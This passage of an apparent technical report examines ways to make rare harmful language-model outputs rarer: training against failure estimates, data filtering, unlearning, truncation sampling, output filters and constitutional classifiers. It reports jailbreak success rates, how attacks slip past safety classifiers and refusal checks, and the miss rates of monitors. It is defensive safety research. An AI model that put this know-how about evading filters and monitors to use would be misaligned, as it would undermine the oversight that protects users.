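Wu and Hilton suggest a more general approach, which is to estimate the probability of failure and train the model to lower the estimate. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, gradient descent can reduce it like any other loss.

With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training. The estimate is

(1/n) × Σᵢ [D(cᵢ) / q(cᵢ)] × h(cᵢ)

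where the prompts cᵢ come from a search distribution q, D is their distribution in real use, and h(cᵢ) is 1 if the model fails on cᵢ and 0 if not. For training, a smooth score would have to replace h. Only prompts on which the model fails, or nearly fails, contribute, so training lowers the estimate by fixing the failures that the search found. The weights D/q add one refinement, since they put more effort into failures that users are likely to meet.

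If the search finds no failures, the estimate is zero and there is nothing to train on. Methods that extrapolate from activations, such as Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), don't need an example of the failure, so they might still provide an estimate to train against.

Training against an estimate can also make it less accurate. QLD treats two parts of the model's activations as independent. Suppose a failure requires an extreme value in both parts, and each is extreme 1 time in 1,000. QLD would estimate the probability of failure at one in a million, but if the two parts are always extreme together, the true probability is 1 in 1,000. Training that rewards a low estimate could make the parts dependent in this way instead of making the model safer. Importance sampling has a similar problem if the search keeps finding failures that training has already fixed and misses the rest. A developer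 should therefore check the result with a method that wasn't used in training. Wu and Hilton proposed this kind of training but did not carry it out, so there is no measured reduction to report.

### Filtering the training data

A model can't give harmful instructions that it never learned and can't work out. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

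The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Filtering also works only for harm that depends on specialised text. It would not stop a model from wrongly guessing that two medicines are safe together, and removing too much medical text could make such guesses more common. The study measured knowledge and resistance to retraining but did not estimate the probability of a rare harmful answer. Still, a model without the necessary knowledge should give useful harmful instructions less often, however rare they already are.

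### Unlearning and what comes back

Filtering requires pretraining the model again, which is expensive. Unlearning instead tries to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it against a "forget set" of unwanted material, usually while also training it on material it should keep. *Leak@k* tests whether the knowledge returns when the model answers the same question many times. One of its benchmarks, TOFU, consists of questions about invented authors. The paper uses 200 answers per question from a small Llama model to estimate the chance that at least one of k answers would reveal the forgotten fact.

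| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| After unlearning with NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| After unlearning with RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Trained without the forget set | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

NPO, a widely used method that resembles preference training with only rejected answers, removed little. But some correct answers may not be leaks, since the model in the last row had never seen the facts and still got 62.2% of the questions right at least once in 128 attempts. Some facts, such as an author's field of study, are easy to guess, and the automatic judge may have accepted some wrong answers. NPO's 74.5% should therefore be compared with 62.2% rather than with zero.

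RULE, the method that *Leak@k* introduces, repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds those that reveal the forgotten facts to the forget set. Like RePULSe, it trains on the bad answers the model tends to give. The resulting model scored slightly higher than the original on the benchmark's measure of other knowledge. But its 4.1% rate is far below that of a model that never saw the facts, so RULE seems to have taught the model to avoid the right answers, even as guesses. This helps prevent leaks, but it differs from forgetting, since a model that had only forgotten the facts would still sometimes guess them.

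RULE did less well on a benchmark of news articles, where its average leakage score was 0.50 after 16 answers, compared with 0.54 for the best competing method shown. It also samples only from the model itself and has no second model to find rare leaks, so it would probably miss a leak that occurs once in 100,000 answers. The tests are the most direct measurements of repeated sampling in this area, but they stop at 128 answers. *Leak@k* fits a curve to how leakage grows with more answers. For RULE on the invented authors, that curve gives about 3% at 128 answers, below the measured 4.1%, so extending it to millions of answers would probably underestimate leakage.

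Another remedy is to make the model's answers less varied, so that sampled answers stay close to the greedy one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* proposes a loss that does this by reducing the entropy of the model's predictions, and reports much better unlearning under sampling. *Leak@k* did not reproduce the benefit. With the entropy loss added to NPO, leakage after 128 answers was 76.4%, slightly higher than with NPO alone.

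Strong unlearning can also break a model. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, a version of Zephyr-7B trained with NPO appeared not to leak, no matter how many answers the researchers sampled. When they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it over 90% of the time. When they asked for free text, it wrote gibberish.

### The cost in helpfulness

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the model with the highest average return still gives harmful answers a small probability, so any model that gives them less must have a lower average return. In principle, the reduction can be tiny. In the earlier example with a reward gap of 5 and a penalty weight of 1, the best model has a harm probability of 6.8 × 10⁻⁵. Removing all the harmful answers and keeping the others in the same proportions would lower the return by only about 0.00007.

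Real training can't remove only the harmful answers, because it also changes the probabilities of similar harmless ones. A model may start refusing reasonable questions about medicines or security, which is called over-refusal. The usual measures of lost performance can miss this. If a refusal scores 5 points less than a helpful answer, needlessly refusing 1 harmless prompt in 1,000 lowers the average reward by only 0.005. Perplexity on ordinary text might not change at all.

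At scale, such small changes matter as much as rare harms do. In the earlier example of a service with 2.5 billion prompts a day, 250,000 risky prompts led to about 250 harmful answers. Training that made those answers ten times rarer would prevent 225 of them a day. If it also caused the model to refuse 1 in 1,000 harmless prompts, it would add about 2.5 million needless refusals a day, or roughly 11,000 for each harmful answer prevented. That many refusals might be justified to prevent instructions for a weapon, but hardly to prevent a swear word.

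## Can sampling rules and output filters stop rare harmful answers?

A developer can also control what reaches users without changing the model. Sampling rules limit which tokens the software may draw, and filters block harmful answers during or after generation. Unlike training, a sampling rule can make a token's probability exactly zero.

### What each rule removes

Truncation rules discard unlikely tokens before each draw and rescale the remaining probabilities. Top-k, the rule used in the tree-search experiments, keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p to cut off the "unreliable tail" of a model's distribution. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the highest probability.

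Suppose someone asks a model about two medicines that are dangerous together, and the model has six possible first tokens for its reply. One is "Perfectly", which begins the false answer "Perfectly safe", and another is "Purple", which is nonsense.

| First token | Original | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 5 | Top-p, p = 0.95 | Min-p, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
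| Avoid | 0.18 | 0.061 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Taking | 0.08 | 0.012 | 0.08 | 0.083 | 0.08 |
| Ask | 0.0385 | 0.0028 | 0.0385 | 0 | 0.0386 |
| Perfectly | 0.001 | 0.0000019 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Purple | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes "Perfectly" about 530 times rarer but removes no tokens. Top-k removes only "Purple". Top-p removes "Perfectly", but also "Ask", which might have begun sensible advice to ask a pharmacist. Min-p removes only the bad tokens, because its cut-off here, 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, happens to fall between their probabilities and those of the good tokens.

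These results also depend on the temperature. La Rosa (2026) explains in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, while the tokens kept by top-p and min-p vary with temperature if the software applies it first. At a temperature of 2.5, min-p would keep both "Perfectly" and "Purple".

As Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) point out in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, nearly all the rules in use rank tokens by probability and keep the top of the list, differing only in where they cut. So they cannot remove a harmful token and keep a less probable harmless one.

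### Truncation as undoing smoothing

John Hewitt, Christopher Manning and Percy Liang put the case for truncation in mathematical form in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*. They treat the model's probability for a token as a mixture:

p(x) = λ d(x) + (1 − λ) u(x)

Here d(x) is the token's true frequency in that context, and u(x) is a nearly uniform distribution that gives every token a little probability. The mass-covering loss produces this smoothing, and truncation is meant to undo it by keeping only tokens with d(x) above zero.

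With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a smoothing weight of 20%, smoothing gives each token a probability of about 4 in a million. Any token well above that level must occur in real text, so a rule that removes it is too strict. Top-p often removes such tokens. For example, GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 removes every other next token, including other surnames.

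Hewitt and colleagues propose η-sampling, which discards tokens below the threshold

η = min(ε, √ε × exp(−entropy))

The threshold in η-sampling falls when many next words are plausible. In a test on long documents, people preferred endings from η-sampling to those from top-p by 53% to 40%.

With ε at 0.0009, a value the researchers suggest as a guide, η-sampling would remove "Purple" from the table and keep "Perfectly". This is correct by the standard of desmoothing, because people do write "Perfectly safe" about medicines, sometimes wrongly. The goal of desmoothing is to recover the distribution of the training text, including its bad advice, so at best it removes only the leftover probability that doesn't match that text.

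*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) made the guarantee more precise by proving that a high enough threshold keeps only tokens that can occur, meaning those with a true probability above zero. If the model never gives a token less than exp(−δ) times its true probability, a threshold of 1 − exp(−δ) is enough. For example, if the model gives every token at least 99% of its true probability, at most 1% is left for tokens that can't occur, so a threshold of 1% excludes them all. But it also excludes every token that can occur if the model gives it a probability below 1%.

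Finlayson and colleagues then looked for a way to keep some of those tokens. A model computes tens of thousands of logits from a much smaller set of internal numbers, so it can't set each logit independently, which causes predictable errors. Their method uses the pattern of errors to work out which tokens must occur in real text. It can drop a token and keep a less probable one, and in pilot tests it did better than ordinary thresholds at generating text close to greedy decoding. But it also selects tokens that people would write, whether or not they are harmful.

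### Harmful answers made of likely tokens

Truncation removes tokens that are unlikely at a single step, but an answer can be very unlikely overall even when none of its tokens is unlikely. Suppose a harmful answer requires six unsafe word choices, each with a probability of 0.1 against 0.9 for the safe word. The answer's probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05 keep both words every time, so neither rule makes the answer rarer. The lower bounds that Nazeri and colleagues computed for Llama-3.2-3B stayed above zero even with only ten tokens allowed at each step.

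Rescaling can even make harmful answers slightly more common. In the table, top-p raises the probability of "Taking" from 0.08 to 0.083, so any answer that begins "Taking both is fine" becomes 4% more likely.

Greedy decoding removes every answer but one, and that one may be harmful. Suppose a model's first token is "Sure" with probability 0.40, which always leads to a harmful answer, and "I" with probability 0.35 or "Sorry" with probability 0.25, which always lead to refusals. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gives a harmful answer 40% of the time. This rises to 46% at a temperature of 0.5, 79% at 0.1, and 100% under greedy decoding, although refusals had 60% of the original probability. The models tested by Angell and colleagues gave harmful greedy answers to between 0.3% and 16.6% of harmful prompts, and would give the same answers every time. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports a case in which lowering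 the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a safe answer into a harmful one, though a single pair of answers could differ by chance.

### What truncation costs, and its effect on safety

The main drawback of sampling rules is that they reduce variety. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) checked how many tokens in human-written text five open models could have produced under common settings. Top-k ruled out 18.1% of the tokens at k = 10 and 8.1% at k = 50. Top-p ruled out 8.0% at 0.9 and 3.9% at 0.95. The excluded tokens were mostly content words, which carry the meaning. In a separate comparison, a fixed minimum probability ruled out fewer tokens than top-p at 0.9 (4.2% against 8.8%).

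Some of the words that truncation removes matter for safety. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), which proposes a cut-off that doesn't depend on temperature, acknowledges that aggressive truncation can remove the correct answer to a question about a rare fact. If a model usually gets a drug interaction wrong and occasionally gives the right warning, truncation could make it get the interaction wrong every time.

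Truncation changes accuracy on ordinary tasks little at normal temperatures. La Rosa tested six truncation settings on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. For models that stayed accurate as the temperature rose, no setting beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, and the largest observed gain was 3.3 percentage points. Other models produced endless or incoherent text at 1.3, and every truncation rule helped them at that temperature.

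The evidence on harm mostly favours tighter sampling. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), jailbreaks generally succeeded more often as the temperature, p or k rose, and temperature had the largest effect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that Llama-based models were more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but found no clear effect for Mistral-based models. Larsen, however, found the least full compliance at a temperature of 1, as noted earlier.

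Truncation keeps text coherent at high temperatures, which can make an unwanted answer more usable. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled from seven models at a temperature of 2 with truncation. When a model would have refused a prompt under greedy decoding, it still refused 91.9% of the time on average. But when each of these prompts was sampled ten times, 14.5% to 38.2% of them, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, so not all of these answers were harmful.

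Their remedy first decodes a few tokens greedily. If the answer starts like a refusal, the software completes and returns it. Otherwise, it discards those tokens and samples normally. This raised the average rate of preserved refusals to 98.3% and added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other prompts. It doesn't protect against harmful greedy answers. It also doesn't help with prompts whose greedy answer is helpful and harmless, for which 0.7% to 1.4% of sampled answers were harmful.

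### How much a filter removes

Filters look at what the model has written. If the model answers harmfully at rate p and the filter misses a fraction m of those answers, then

rate of harmful answers shown = p × m

This is exact only if m is the share missed among the harmful answers this model gives real users. Developers usually measure m on a test collection, which may contain a different mix of harmful answers.

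Suppose a model gives a billion answers a day and one in a million is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful answers a day. In the filter's test collection, 90% of the harmful answers are of familiar kinds, and the filter catches them all. The other 10% are of rare kinds, and it misses half of them. Its average miss rate is 5%, which suggests that 50 harmful answers a day would get through. But safety training has probably suppressed the familiar kinds in the model, so rare kinds may make up most of the 1,000 harmful answers it still gives.

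| Share of rare kinds among the model's harmful answers | Miss rate m | Harmful answers shown per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the test | 5% | 50 |
| 50% | 25% | 250 |
| 90% | 45% | 450 |
| 100% | 50% | 500 |

Howard and colleagues give a real example of such overlap, with a check on refusals instead of a filter. Under ordinary sampling, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of the time on prompts that it would have refused under greedy decoding. The check missed 2.52% of these prompts. If the two failures had been unrelated, both would have occurred for about 0.2% of the answers. Both occurred for 1.08%, five times as many, because the model failed to refuse 40% of the time on the prompts that the check missed.

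A developer needs harmful answers from the model itself to measure m properly. Importance sampling can supply them, as long as the developer keeps each answer's weight. Even 100 equally weighted answers give only a rough estimate. If the filter misses 5 of them, the 95% interval for m runs from 1.6% to 11.3%.

Some harmful answers are hard for any filter to catch. If a user asks about combining two medicines that interact, a filter can't reliably block the answer "Perfectly safe" unless it has information about the interaction. A filter trained on text similar to the model's may lack that information too.

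False alarms are a bigger problem, because so many answers are harmless. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.05% of a billion daily answers blocks 500,000 harmless ones a day. If it also misses 45% of the 1,000 harmful answers, it stops 550, so it blocks about 900 harmless answers for each harmful one. To block no more harmless answers than harmful ones, it could wrongly block only about one answer in 1.8 million.

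### Constitutional classifiers

The best-documented filters of this kind come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. They had a language model use the list to generate harmful and harmless examples, then trained one classifier on prompts and another on answers. The answer classifier scores an answer at every token and can stop it partway through.

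In an automated test with new attacks seeking information about chemical weapons, the model refused 14% of the attacks without the classifiers and over 95% with them. The share that got through fell from 86% to under 5%, which implies that the classifiers missed less than about 6% of the attacks that the model alone would have let through. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. At a billion answers a day, that increase in refusals would mean 3.8 million extra refusals daily.

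Checking an answer as it appears avoids a delay, but the user still has any text shown before the filter stops it. In early tests, a software error also let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The miss rate should therefore be measured for the whole system, including the software that acts on the classifier's score.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

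| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk failures found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production system needs so little extra compute because its first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations the model already computes. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combined the two scores. The errors of the probe and the classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, so combining the probe with the classifier caught more attacks.

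The reductions in cost and refusals are large and well measured, but the gain in robustness over the previous generation is less certain. At the previous generation's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The systems that the testers attacked also protected different models. Expert testers outside the main programme found attacks on the third system that worked across all the questions.

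The figure of one failure in 198,000 attempts counts successful attack strategies among all attempts, most of which would never have produced a harmful answer, so it isn't a value of m either. Once someone finds a strategy that works, they can reuse it, so a single failure could quickly lead to many harmful answers.

The rate of false alarms also depends on the traffic. The researchers set several of the classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but the first three systems refused only 0.036% to 0.073% of real traffic, including justified refusals. The classifiers cover only weapons. A developer who wanted to block many kinds of harm would need filters for each, with their own false alarms.

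### Finding and fixing harm after release

Filters can also run on answers that users have already seen, to show the developer what to fix. This works well for harms that repeat. If a filter has an independent 50% chance of catching each case, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one in five. But a filter may miss every case of a certain kind of harm, so developers also need reports from users.

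Constitutional classifiers suit quick repairs because the developer can add a rule to the written list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without retraining the main model. In the earlier example, a bad update caused 25,000 harmful answers a day. Fixing the fault after two days would limit the total to 50,000, compared with over nine million if it lasted a year.

Patching is much less effective against unlucky draws. If a service gives 1,000 harmful answers a day and no two are alike, blocking each one after it appears prevents almost nothing. A patch helps only if the answers have enough in common for a retrained classifier to detect new ones.

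Even a perfect patch made after a harmful event prevents only repeats, so it comes too late when a single event is unacceptable. If an irreversible harm occurs once in 100 billion answers, a model that gives a billion answers a day has a 97% chance of causing at least one within a year. Monitoring can still help if the damage takes several steps, because the developer may notice the person before the last step. If an agent can do the damage in a single step, any check has to finish before the agent acts.
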